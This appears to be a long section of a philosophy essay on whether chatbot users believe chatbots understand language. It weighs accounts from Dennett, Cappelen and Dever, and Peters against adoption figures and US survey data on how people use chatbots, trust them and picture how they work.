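The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to describe people who talk as if machines had minds, without deciding whether they mean it. In work from the 1970s onwards, including *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material make-up. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires and works out what it would sensibly do given them. Someone playing chess against a computer has little hope of predicting its moves from its circuits or code, and will find it far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

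A chatbot user can do the same. Suppose a user asks how to keep a python happy and gets advice about software. The user thinks "it believes I mean the programming language", adds that the python is a snake, and correctly expects the next answer to be about heat lamps. A description of how the added words changed the probabilities of the next tokens would be more accurate in its details, but no user could work it out in time for it to be useful.

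Taking the stance involves more than reading a machine's output as language. As Mallory points out, people can treat a calculator's display as the answer to a question without thinking that the calculator believes the answer. Taking the stance also differs from make-believe, because its purpose is prediction and it fails if the predictions are wrong.

What the intentional stance implies about users' beliefs depends on how much of Dennett's philosophy one accepts. If the stance is only a habit of prediction, it implies nothing about them. A chess player may say that the computer "wants" the bishop and deny a moment later that computers want anything. But Dennett also held that having beliefs is little more than behaving in ways that the stance predicts reliably and across many situations. If he is right, users who find that the stance keeps working have good grounds for saying that chatbots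 have beliefs, and treating a chatbot as if it had beliefs comes close to believing that it has them. Critics reply that this sets too low a standard for belief, because the stance also works, in a small way, for a thermostat that "wants" the room at 20 degrees.

The stance can also fail. A person who says they have read an essay, and quotes from it, has normally read it. Guinzburg expected the same of ChatGPT and was mistaken. Someone who took the design stance, treating ChatGPT as a system that produces likely text and cannot open every link, would have predicted its behaviour better. A user can switch stances within one conversation, treating the chatbot as a helper while things go well and as software when they don't.

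### The view that users are right

Cappelen and Dever take users' impressions at face value and count them as evidence about chatbots. They argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, and that very many people have used this ability when interacting with LLMs and judged that the systems say things, believe things and act intentionally. They conclude that there is a vast amount of strong evidence that LLMs do these things, and that everyone should accept that they do unless there is good evidence against it.

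From there, they argue that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it. They add that whatever knows things has beliefs, and that answering questions is an action, which requires intentions and goals. They conclude that LLMs are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents".

Cappelen and Dever's argument comes closer than anything else in the literature to defending reasoning from popularity. They say that the "sheer scale and consistency" with which people describe LLMs in mental terms gives the practice weight as evidence. But they accept only the popularity argument's claim that users take chatbots to understand, and reject its claim that the public is mistaken. Their evidence also consists of descriptions and judgements, not the number of users. Their examples come from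 news reports, blogs and online forums. They also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024), which measured language that describes technology in human terms in more than 600,000 research papers and over 13,000 news articles, and found that it was increasing. Researchers and journalists wrote those texts, whereas most chatbot users never publish anything about chatbots.

Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that people speak loosely, and they propose a test for when this is happening. Someone who says that their refrigerator is angry will take it back at once if a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry. Someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will not take it back, and will probably add that the directions were very detailed. They also note that people can say that Simon answered the question and so did Claude, which would be odd if "answered"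 were literal for Simon and loose for Claude.

This is a good test, but they made up the conversations that illustrate it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who also did not ask any users, expect a reader to admit under pressure that the output has no meaning. The two predictions concern slightly different questions, since a person could insist that ChatGPT told them the way and still agree that it meant nothing by it. Even a user who refuses to retract, saying "Yes, it gave me detailed directions", may be expressing only a belief in functional understanding.

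The claim that people are excellent at detecting minds is also less secure than it looks, because it relies on easy cases. Cappelen and Dever would put our reliability at well over 99 per cent because we hardly ever mistake a person for a mindless thing or a refrigerator for a thinking one. But until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long conversation was human, so people have had little chance to find out whether they are detecting minds or just fluent conversation.

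Cappelen and Dever answer the obvious counterexample, ELIZA, by saying that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. They mention a vice-president who typed to it without knowing it was a program and wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. But he then asked to talk in person, which suggests that he was annoyed and still thought he was typing to a colleague.

Their claim about users does not depend on their claim about chatbots. Most users may sincerely judge that chatbots understand them, whether or not that judgement is correct.

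### One sentence, many attitudes

Each account so far treats one attitude as typical. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that people could be expressing with the same words. The paper is about the statement that a chatbot is conscious, which is a stronger claim than that it understands language, but Peters thinks much of the analysis applies to other descriptions of AI as human-like.

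Four of the attitudes involve no belief. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, advertises it as caring while stating on a help page that it is not sentient. A person answering a survey may give the answer that seems expected. A member of a fan forum may be showing loyalty to the group, and another user may be enjoying a fiction, as Mallory supposes. A fifth attitude is acceptance, in which someone adopts the idea as a working assumption without judging it to be true, perhaps out of caution about harming a being that might be conscious. A person with an in-between belief sincerely says yes but has other reactions that do not fit that answer. Full belief may be open to evidence, or bias may protect it. The last two attitudes are delusions in the psychiatric sense, one with content that is implausible but possible and the other with fantastical content.

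If Peters is right, there are about ten options, and Mallory's dilemma includes only two. Talk of mass delusion also fits poorly with the psychiatric definition, under which a delusion withstands overwhelming evidence, interferes with a person's life and is not something that others in the same culture typically share. A belief that most chatbot users held could hardly meet the last condition. If it were false, it would be a common error, like the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains.

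Peters then asks when people deserve blame for such beliefs, using the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of epistemic innocence. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly helps the person gain or keep knowledge and they have no available alternative that is less irrational and would bring the same benefit. An alternative can be unavailable because the person cannot access it, because giving up the old belief would be too emotionally difficult, or because the alternative makes no sense to them.

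Peters applies the conditions to four sorts of user. Someone who knows little about computers may not understand how a mere machine could talk so well. Believing that the chatbot is conscious explains this and makes it easier to keep exploring, so the belief can be innocent. It can also be innocent in someone isolated or bereaved, because the sense of a conscious listener helps them keep talking and remembering, although Peters warns that delusions may do more harm than good. The belief is not innocent in people who could easily think otherwise but find it more entertaining, or in technically trained people who ignore what they know.

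These users are imagined, and the condition about benefits is so loose that many comforting beliefs would meet it. The paper is still useful for separating error from bad reasoning. A first-time user who concludes from a fluent conversation that the chatbot is conscious, and drops the idea on learning more, was wrong but not irrational, so the belief does not need to be excused as innocent.

### What each account predicts

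Few of these authors predict how users would behave, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their accounts. The delusion thesis and the view that users are right lead to almost the same predictions because, according to both, users sincerely believe that chatbots understand. Evidence about users therefore cannot show which of the two is correct, but it can help distinguish them from the other accounts.

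| Account | What users will say if someone asks whether the chatbot really understands | What users will do |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion thesis | "Yes", and they will mean it literally | Let the belief guide them outside the conversation, for example by worrying about switching the chatbot off |
| Make-believe | They will admit, at least when pressed, that they were playing along | Talk to the chatbot as if to a person, but keep this apart from their other beliefs and plans |
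| Meaning without a mind | "Yes", "no" or "I've never thought about it", while agreeing on what its sentences mean | Check whether its statements are true, and treat false ones as errors |
| Intentional stance | They will say that it "thinks" or "wants" things, and may add that this is just the easiest way to put it | Reword requests to correct its supposed beliefs, and start talking about software when their predictions fail |
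| Users are right | "Yes", with examples, and they will not take it back | Treat a few good answers as a sign that it knows the subject, as they would with a person |
| Many attitudes | Often "yes", but the answer will change with the setting and the follow-up questions | Behave very differently from others who gave the same answer |

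## What adoption figures can show

Each of these accounts is compatible with chatbots having a very large number of users. Adoption figures could still favour one account, but only if that account makes wide use more likely than the others do. Whether it does depends on how many people use chatbots, what they use them for and what other reasons they have for using them.

### How many people use chatbots

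OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of December 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report. The company's figure in February was 900 million. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, because one person with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can count more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower gave an estimate of similar size, one billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app in June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

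Surveys count people rather than accounts, and the United States has several recent ones. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49 per cent said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In August 2024 the figure was 33 per cent, but Pew had then asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot. The older wording also counts people who tried one and gave up, so the real rise may be a little larger than 16 points.

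Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report a higher figure from a survey of 1,505 adults that Elon University ran in May 2026. In their survey, 65 per cent had used a large language model in the past week. This is odd at first sight, because more people should say that they ever use a chatbot than that they used one in the last seven days. In the Pew survey, only 34 per cent used one several times a week or more. The figures for individual chatbots suggest where the difference comes from:

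| Chatbot | Adults who ever use it, February 2026 (Pew) | Adults who used it in the past week, May 2026 (Elon) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 43% |
| Gemini | 24% | 38% |
| Copilot | 17% | 19% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 13% |
| Claude | 6% | 9% |
| Grok | 8% | 7% |

About the same share of respondents said they used ChatGPT in both surveys, but far more said they used Gemini in the Elon one. Google builds Gemini into its search engine and into Android phones, so some people may have counted reading an AI summary above their search results as using Gemini. Pew asked about such summaries separately, and 60 per cent of adults said they read them, while another 10 per cent weren't sure. Real growth in Gemini use between February and May could also explain part of the gap, as could differences between the samples.

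Rainie and Anderson compare their 65 per cent with 52 per cent in early 2025, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. SSRS's *Close Encounters of the AI Kind*, which describes the earlier survey, refers to adults who "have used" these models, a looser standard than use in the past week.

The broadest wording gives the highest figure. For the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, interviewers asked whether people had used "AI tools" for any of eight activities. Twenty-seven per cent volunteered that they had never used any, so up to 73 per cent had. The higher figures are, if anything, worse evidence for the popularity argument, because they can include people who have never had a conversation with a language model and have only read a paragraph from one above some search results.

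### How far a user count can shift the odds

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that most users believe chatbots understand language. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody gives it a 50 per cent chance at the outset. Suppose also that chatbots would become widely used with probability 0.9 if most users held this belief, and with probability 0.8 if most did not. Once this person learns that chatbots are in wide use, the probability of the hypothesis becomes

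(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

In this example, learning that chatbots have a billion users raises the probability that users think they understand language from 50 per cent to 53. An observation with a probability of 0.6 if users hold that belief and 0.2 if they don't would have raised it to 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 per cent, even though it was less likely than wide use in either case. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.1 for wide use and 3 for the other observation. A second billion users would add very little evidence, because whatever made the first billion likely without the belief would also make the second likely.

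A defender of the popularity argument can dispute the 0.8. If hardly anyone would use a chatbot that they thought did not understand them, that number should be small, and popularity would be strong evidence that users think chatbots understand language. So the argument depends on whether people have enough other reasons to use chatbots.

What adoption figures can show depends partly on the sense of "understand". Anyone who keeps typing open-ended requests into a chatbot presumably expects suitable replies, so repeated use by a billion people is decent evidence that many users think chatbots have functional understanding. It is much weaker evidence about whether they think chatbots have semantic or felt understanding.

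### Other reasons for using a chatbot

Many people find chatbots useful. In the Pew survey, 61 per cent of users said chatbots help their productivity, and 58 per cent said chatbots help keep them informed. Only 16 per cent said chatbots make them happier, and 13 per cent said chatbots help their relationships with other people.

Most users also pay nothing. DoNews relays a figure of just over 100 million paying users, or about one in twelve. Mild curiosity is enough to make someone try a free product, whether or not they think it understands language.

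Some people never set out to get a chatbot. Google adds AI summaries to its search results, Microsoft puts Copilot into Windows and its office software, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram. Copilot was the only chatbot in the Elon survey that most users did not use mainly for personal purposes, which suggests that many of them have it because their employer bought Microsoft's software.

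Gottfried and colleagues found that 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Some of them may feel they have little choice. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They report in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that about half of the employees feared being left behind if they did not use AI.

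Some people use chatbots without liking them much. A quarter of the users in the Pew survey said they enjoyed using them "not too much" or "not at all". Wide use does not mean that the public approves of AI, either. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66 per cent, and also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, at 48 per cent.

None of this shows that users lack the belief, since someone can find a chatbot useful, get it for free and also think that it understands every word. But people have so many other reasons to use chatbots that chatbots would probably have become popular whether or not users held the belief, as Siri did with a much poorer command of language.

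### What people do with chatbots

More people use chatbots to look things up than to confide in them, though confiding might be a better sign that users feel understood. Among chatbot users in the Pew survey, 86 per cent use them to search for information, and 63 per cent of those with jobs use them for work. About half use them for fun, and nearly half use them to make or edit images. Forty-two per cent use them for medical advice, 20 per cent for emotional support or advice, and 8 per cent for companionship.

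These are shares of people who have ever done something, however rarely. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) measured shares of messages instead, using automated classifiers to sort a large sample from OpenAI's records by topic. Nearly 80 per cent of messages fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent, and games and role play 0.4 per cent. The two sets of figures are compatible if many people have asked a chatbot for personal advice at some point but few do it often. Message counts also understate the importance of some conversations, since one message about a divorce may matter more to the sender than many about recipes.

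Some uses involve open pretence. Rainie and Anderson found that 24 per cent of users use a chatbot to rehearse encounters before having them with a real person. An employee who practises asking for a raise by having ChatGPT play their manager knows that it is not their manager. Mallory's make-believe account fits this case easily, though here the user has set up the game.

People's reasons for using chatbots are a slightly better guide to what they believe than the number of users. Someone who turns to a chatbot for companionship has more reason to care whether it understands them than someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. But even seeking companionship is weak evidence that someone thinks a chatbot understands them, as Weizenbaum's secretary showed, and only 8 per cent of users seek it.

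### What predicts adoption

Researchers studied why people adopt new software long before chatbots became popular. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, set out what became known as the technology acceptance model, in which people adopt a system if they think it will be useful and easy to use. In two studies with 152 users of four programs, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with people's predictions of their own future use. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis did not need to ask whether people thought the software understood them. Later models added other influences, such as what colleagues and friends expect.

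Researchers who apply these models to robots and chatbots often add anthropomorphism, which does seem to play some part. Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Anthropomorphism in Service Provision*, combined 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, a term that in their paper includes chatbots. They found that seeing a machine as humanlike can make customers more willing to use it, depending on the type of robot and service. Much of this influence comes indirectly, through other judgements such as how intelligent and useful the machine seems. Gursoy, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Consumers Acceptance of Artificially Intelligent (AI) Device Use in Service Delivery*, found that people who saw such devices as more humanlike expected them to take more effort to use, which could work against adoption.

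This is some evidence for the link that the popularity argument depends on. If a chatbot seems more useful because it seems humanlike, the impression that it has a mind could be one cause of its popularity. But the studies mostly measure what people intend to do with a machine, and many of the machines had bodies. A person may also call a chatbot humanlike because of its friendly tone, without having any opinion on whether it understands language.

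### Use without much trust

A poll with questions on both use and trust can show directly whether people who use a tool also trust it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 51 per cent of adults had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. Asked how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI, 3 per cent said almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time and 27 per cent hardly ever.

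The published figures do not break down trust by use. But even if all of the 21 per cent of adults who trust AI most or almost all of the time had used it for research, another 30 per cent would have used it for research without trusting it that much. That is nearly six in ten of the people who have used AI for research, and the real share is probably higher.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent, while trust hardly changed. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contrast between use and trust a striking contradiction, but people can consult a source without fully trusting it. A student can start an essay with Wikipedia and still check the references. In the Elon survey, 66 per cent of chatbot users said they check a chatbot's answers against other sources, and 51 per cent said they had stopped using a chatbot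 because it performed badly. Yet 73 per cent follow a chatbot's recommendations at least sometimes, so they also rely on it. These figures are self-reported, and people may check less often than they say. The experiments discussed later are a better test of how far people trust a chatbot when it is wrong.

The gap between use and trust also appears outside the United States. In the survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 66 per cent of people across the 47 countries used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. People in emerging economies both used AI more and trusted it more than people in rich countries, so use and trust are related, but people can use AI without trusting it.

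Trust and understanding are only loosely connected, which limits how much the polls count against the popularity argument. People trust pocket calculators without thinking that calculators understand anything, and they may distrust a salesman who understands them perfectly. The polls show that chatbots can be widely used even when people have a low opinion of their output, but a sceptical user may still think that the chatbot understood the question before it got the answer wrong.

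People who avoid chatbots could in principle provide a further test. If belief in understanding drove adoption, non-users might say that they stay away because chatbots do not understand them. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), an article based on the same Pew survey, lists how many non-users called each of five suggested reasons a major one:

- not being interested (60 per cent)
- worry about how their personal information will be used (54 per cent)
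- not trusting chatbots to give accurate information (45 per cent)
- not knowing how to use them (29 per cent)
- fear that others will judge them (3 per cent)

Pew did not include a chatbot's lack of understanding among the reasons people could choose for not using one. The nearest option was inaccuracy, but a person may distrust a chatbot's accuracy without having a view on whether it understands language. The responses do suggest that many non-users have practical reasons or don't care, and 67 per cent say they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months.

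### Lower AI literacy and greater receptivity

The strongest evidence that misconceptions help to make AI popular comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies of whether people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it, an inclination they call "receptivity". They measured knowledge mostly with multiple-choice tests. In four informal polls, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted the opposite result, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at an insurance company said they would target customers with higher AI literacy.

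One of the studies compared an index of AI skills in 27 countries with an Ipsos survey on attitudes such as whether AI products make life easier. Countries with higher skills scores were less receptive to AI. The researchers estimated that agreement with such statements would be about 6 points lower in a country with twice the skills score of another. Adjusting for wealth, education and life expectancy reduced this difference by about a third.

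In the study most directly about chatbots, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test, saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing, and rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Ratings were on average 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, so students ten answers apart would differ by about half a point. Another study asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. People with lower scores reported more use, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology, desire for autonomy and gender.

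The differences are consistent but not large. In the five studies that related individuals' test scores to their overall receptivity, the reported statistics imply that literacy accounts for between half a per cent and 10 per cent of the variation between people. The researchers also point out that they measured literacy but did not change it, so the studies cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them less receptive.

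Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people who don't know how AI works are more likely to credit it with human attributes when it does something like telling a joke, and so find it magical and awe-inspiring. In a representative American sample of 1,006 people, those with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". This sense of magic accounted for a fairly small part of their greater preference for AI over a human, roughly a tenth to a third based on the reported range.

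Their last study gives the explanation more support. They asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer AI or a human for ten tasks. Some people saw tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Others saw related tasks that don't seem to need them, such as checking facts and sources. People with lower scores were more receptive to AI for the first kind of task, while people with higher scores were more receptive to it for the second. A general fondness for gadgets among less knowledgeable people would not produce this reversal.

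If the explanation is right, some people are drawn to AI partly because they misunderstand it, which is roughly the premise of the popularity argument. But people can find AI magical without believing that it understands. Another result also fits badly with the idea that people use AI because they overrate it. In a study with 1,000 participants, those with lower scores thought AI was less capable than other participants did and feared it more, yet they were slightly more receptive to it. The capabilities included driving a car and composing a song, so we can't tell from these answers whether participants thought AI understood language.

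Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study of past use, which had averaged use of five kinds of tool into one score. The overall link held up, but it came mainly from tools other than chatbots (image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps), which most participants had never used. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and not statistically significant after adjustment for age, income and some other traits. It became significant with the original study's controls, but remained smaller than for the other tools. Inouzhe Valdes chose this split after the data were public. The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies, though it is the only one that measured what individuals said they had done.

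Inouzhe Valdes estimates that someone with an AI literacy score two standard deviations below average had a 73 per cent chance of having used a writing assistant, such as ChatGPT, in the past six months. For someone equally far above average, the chance was 65 per cent. The ratio is about 1.1, so we can infer almost nothing about a person's AI literacy from their use of ChatGPT. For any one of the other tools, such as an AI meditation app or website builder, the chances were 50 and 18 per cent, a ratio of nearly 3. Using one of those tools was therefore a much better sign of low AI literacy than using a chatbot, probably because so many people of every kind were already using chatbots.

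## Surveys of what people think chatbots are and do

Pollsters can ask people directly what they believe about chatbots, which user counts don't show. Some ask about people's mental models, meaning their working ideas of how a chatbot produces its answers. Others ask whether chatbots have mental capacities such as understanding, intentions or feelings. The two kinds of question give rather different pictures of what the public believes.

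### How people think a chatbot produces an answer

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. Their own analysis was mostly about attitudes, but they released the full dataset, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used it to work out how much people knew. One question was about what a chatbot does when someone asks it something. People chose between four answers:

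- It looks up the exact answer in a database (45 per cent).
- It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (28 per cent).
- It follows a script of prewritten responses (21 per cent).
- A human in the background writes the answer (6 per cent).

Regular users answered much like other people, which suggests that using chatbots has little to do with holding a particular idea of how they work. Among regular users, 44 per cent chose the database answer and 27 per cent the word-guessing answer. About 30 per cent of the sample, or some 690 people, used chatbots at least sometimes. If these are the regular users, their figures could be off by about 6 points. The survey could therefore have missed a small difference, but a large one would have shown up.

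The wrong answers also differ from those the popularity argument would lead us to expect. The ELIZA effect would lead people to overrate a chatbot, but two-thirds of these respondents chose the database or the script, both of which are simpler than ChatGPT. A script of prewritten responses is a fair description of ELIZA. The 6 per cent who thought a human wrote the answers presumably expected to be understood by that person rather than by the chatbot.

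This suggests, but doesn't show, that people think chatbots lack understanding. Some respondents may have pictured the chatbot as a kind of librarian, who has to understand a request to fetch the right book. The list also had no answer like "it works out what you mean and thinks of a reply", so anyone who believed that had to pick something else.

Mishra counts the 72 per cent of people who did not choose the answer about guessing words as wrong, and finds this concerning. That is too harsh on those who chose the database. By the time of the poll, ChatGPT and its rivals were searching the web for many questions and showing links to the pages they had used. Someone who had seen this could reasonably choose the answer with "looking up" in it, even though the model still composes the reply and there is no stored "exact answer". The answer that Mishra marks as correct is also disputable as a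 summary of the whole system, for the reasons that Lin gives. And someone who mostly gets good answers from a chatbot might reject the word "guessing" simply because it sounds like a criticism of their quality.

In the same poll, 39 per cent of respondents said that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, 33 per cent that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23 per cent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Use did make a difference on this question, with frequent users more likely to choose the first answer. Older people leaned toward programmers' rules, which is how chatbots worked for most of their lives.

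Mishra also reports that only 51 per cent knew that an AI system "hallucinates" when it makes things up (49 per cent of users and 52 per cent of non-users). Mishra concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but a person can know that ChatGPT invents book titles without knowing the term for it. The wrong answers look more like unfamiliarity with jargon, since 21 per cent took the word to mean that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 per cent that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

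YouGov (2026) had a similar problem when it asked Americans in April what "LLM" stands for. Thirty-four per cent got it right, as did 41 per cent of people who use AI every day. The journalist Taylor Lorenz pointed out that nobody needs to know the abbreviation to use an LLM or to see what it is for. The 48 per cent who said they weren't sure may be the more useful figure. The four answers in the Searchlight poll add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for people without an opinion, so some of the 45 per cent who chose the database may have had no mental model until they saw the list.

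A larger and more recent survey also found that users know little more than other people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 American adults in July 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, and daily users averaged 49. Random guessing would give an average of 50, but people may score lower without being misinformed if they can skip statements or answer "don't know".

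Daily users differed much more in how they rated their own understanding. Eighty-two per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use appears to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. She may be right, but people who already feel confident with technology are probably also quicker to take up a chatbot, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. The sample also came from an online panel with quotas, not a random draw, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

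Lack of exposure can't explain the low scores. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 96 per cent of American adults know at least a little about AI, and the share who have heard a lot about it has risen from 26 per cent in 2022 to about half. People have heard of chatbots and tried them, but most still can't say how they work. Most people can't say how refrigerators work either, so this ignorance is no reason to think they believe chatbots have minds.

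### Whether chatbots act as if they understand

The survey that SSRS ran for Elon University in January 2025 contains a question close to the one that the popularity argument needs. SSRS asked 500 American users of language models to think of the one they used most and say whether they felt that it "acts like it" understands them. The answers were:

| Answer | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Yes, much of the time | 13% |
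| Yes, some of the time | 27% |
| Yes, at least a small amount of the time | 30% |
| No, not at all | 19% |
| Don't know | 11% |

According to the survey's summary, 40 per cent of users think the model acts like it understands them at least some of the time. In the full results, a total of 70 per cent answered "yes". Both figures are correct, because the 40 per cent excludes people who chose "at least a small amount of the time". Writers can therefore support or dispute the claim that most users feel understood by choosing which figure to quote.

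Neither figure measures how many users believe that the chatbot understands them. Users can answer "yes" to this question whether they think the understanding is real or a good imitation, just as viewers can say that an actor in a hospital drama acts like he knows medicine without believing that he does. "Understands you" is also different from "understands what you type". Someone might find that Claude follows every instruction about a spreadsheet and still answer "no, not at all", because they took the question to be about being known as a person.

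About a third of the users regularly had spoken conversations with a model, and 82 per cent of them said that it acts like it understands them. Among the third who never had such conversations, the figure was 53 per cent. With roughly 170 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 29 points. But the groups also differed in other ways. The regular voice users were younger and more often had no education beyond high school, and 84 per cent of them used the models at least several times a week, compared with 33 per cent of those who never spoke to one.

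The regular talkers were also more likely to say that the model cheers them up, expresses sadness, and responds angrily or jealously. Perhaps people who spend hours talking to a chatbot see more of all these behaviours. Some respondents may also tend to say yes to whatever a survey suggests, a well-known problem with long lists of yes-or-no items. If so, that tendency accounts for part of the 82 per cent.

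Still, the popularity argument requires this sort of link between use and attribution, whichever causes the other. If heavy use makes people feel understood, or if people who feel understood become heavy users, then heavy use is a sign of feeling understood. But here it is a sign of an answer to an "acts like" question. A majority of people who never talk to a model aloud also gave that answer, so typing to a chatbot goes with it fairly often too.

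People who use chatbots for company would be expected to attribute the most to them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which ran these surveys, found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have had social interactions with language models. This group is much larger than the 8 per cent of chatbot users who told Pew that they use one for companionship, because Elon's definition covers any social, emotional or personal purpose. In May 2026 the center surveyed 1,000 adults who had used language models in this broader sense.

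*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which the center compiled from that survey, quotes some of the respondents. One describes a confidante that is always available and "understands me". Another thinks it best to stay on AI's "good side". A third heard that Amazon's robots could destroy themselves, concluded that they "must have feelings too in some form", and saw no reason not to be nice to them. A fourth says the relationship is more like one with a teacher who is there to answer questions.

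The person who wrote about feelings in robots seems to mean it, and gives a reason. The person who feels understood begins with "It's like", which may be a comparison or just a common way to begin a sentence. Selected comments can't show how common either view is, but these illustrate how much a survey leaves out when it records such remarks as a "yes".

### Intentions, consciousness and judgement

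Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots have intentions, while Cappelen and Dever say they do. The polling firm Verasight asked the public about this in September 2025. *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37 per cent of respondents said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47 per cent said it probably or definitely does not, and 16 per cent weren't sure.

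Verasight presents these as the views of Americans and mentions a survey of 1,519 adults, but only 353 people answered the question. They seem to be adults who have used AI for mental health or emotional support, because Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment to it* describes the 353 respondents to another question in the same survey that way. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* puts such people at 22 per cent of the full sample, or about 334, which is close to 353.

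So the 37 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to what the average American, or even the average user, thinks. It is more interesting as a finding about people who have confided in a chatbot. Weizenbaum would have worried about these users most, yet fewer than four in ten said that their assistant has intentions. Forty per cent of them also felt no emotional attachment to the AI they used most, while 16 per cent felt very or extremely attached. The sample is too small to show that more of them deny intentions than accept them, because the two shares differ by only 10 points and the margin of error for that difference is about 12. The margin for each share is 6.8 points.

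The best-known survey on the subject seems to point the other way. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* announced that most people say yes, and that two-thirds think AI tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness and can have experiences such as feelings and memories. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published the underlying study of 300 American adults in 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience from 1 to 100 rather than answering yes or no, and the two-thirds are everyone who chose a number above 1.

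A rating of 8 out of 100 may come from somebody who thinks ChatGPT is slightly conscious, or from somebody who is almost sure it isn't but doesn't like to rule anything out. The second person would say no if asked "Do you think ChatGPT is conscious?" The finding that a third of participants chose the lowest rating is therefore easier to interpret than the headline, because those people expressed no doubt.

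Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Together with the similar pattern in the Elon survey, this is the best survey evidence that use and attribution rise together. These findings seem at odds with the Searchlight and Rutgers results, where users had much the same ideas and knowledge as everyone else. A likely explanation is that hours of conversation give people impressions of a chatbot's character but don't teach them how it works.

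Other questions get much lower figures. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found in June 2026 that about 26 per cent of Americans think generative AI can tell true from false, and 20 per cent think it can tell right from wrong. About 42 per cent said that it only does what humans tell it to do. People who gave this last answer could still believe that it understands language, since a waiter also does what people tell him and has to understand them to do it.

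People also rate AI differently on different kinds of mental work. In a YouGov poll reported in Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026), 44 per cent of Americans said AI is better than humans at questions that require factual knowledge, and 18 per cent said it is worse. The corresponding figures were 33 and 28 per cent for complex reasoning, and 25 and 37 per cent for creativity. These results would make sense if many people think of a chatbot as an enormous reference work, as the answers about databases suggest, though nobody asked the same respondents both questions.

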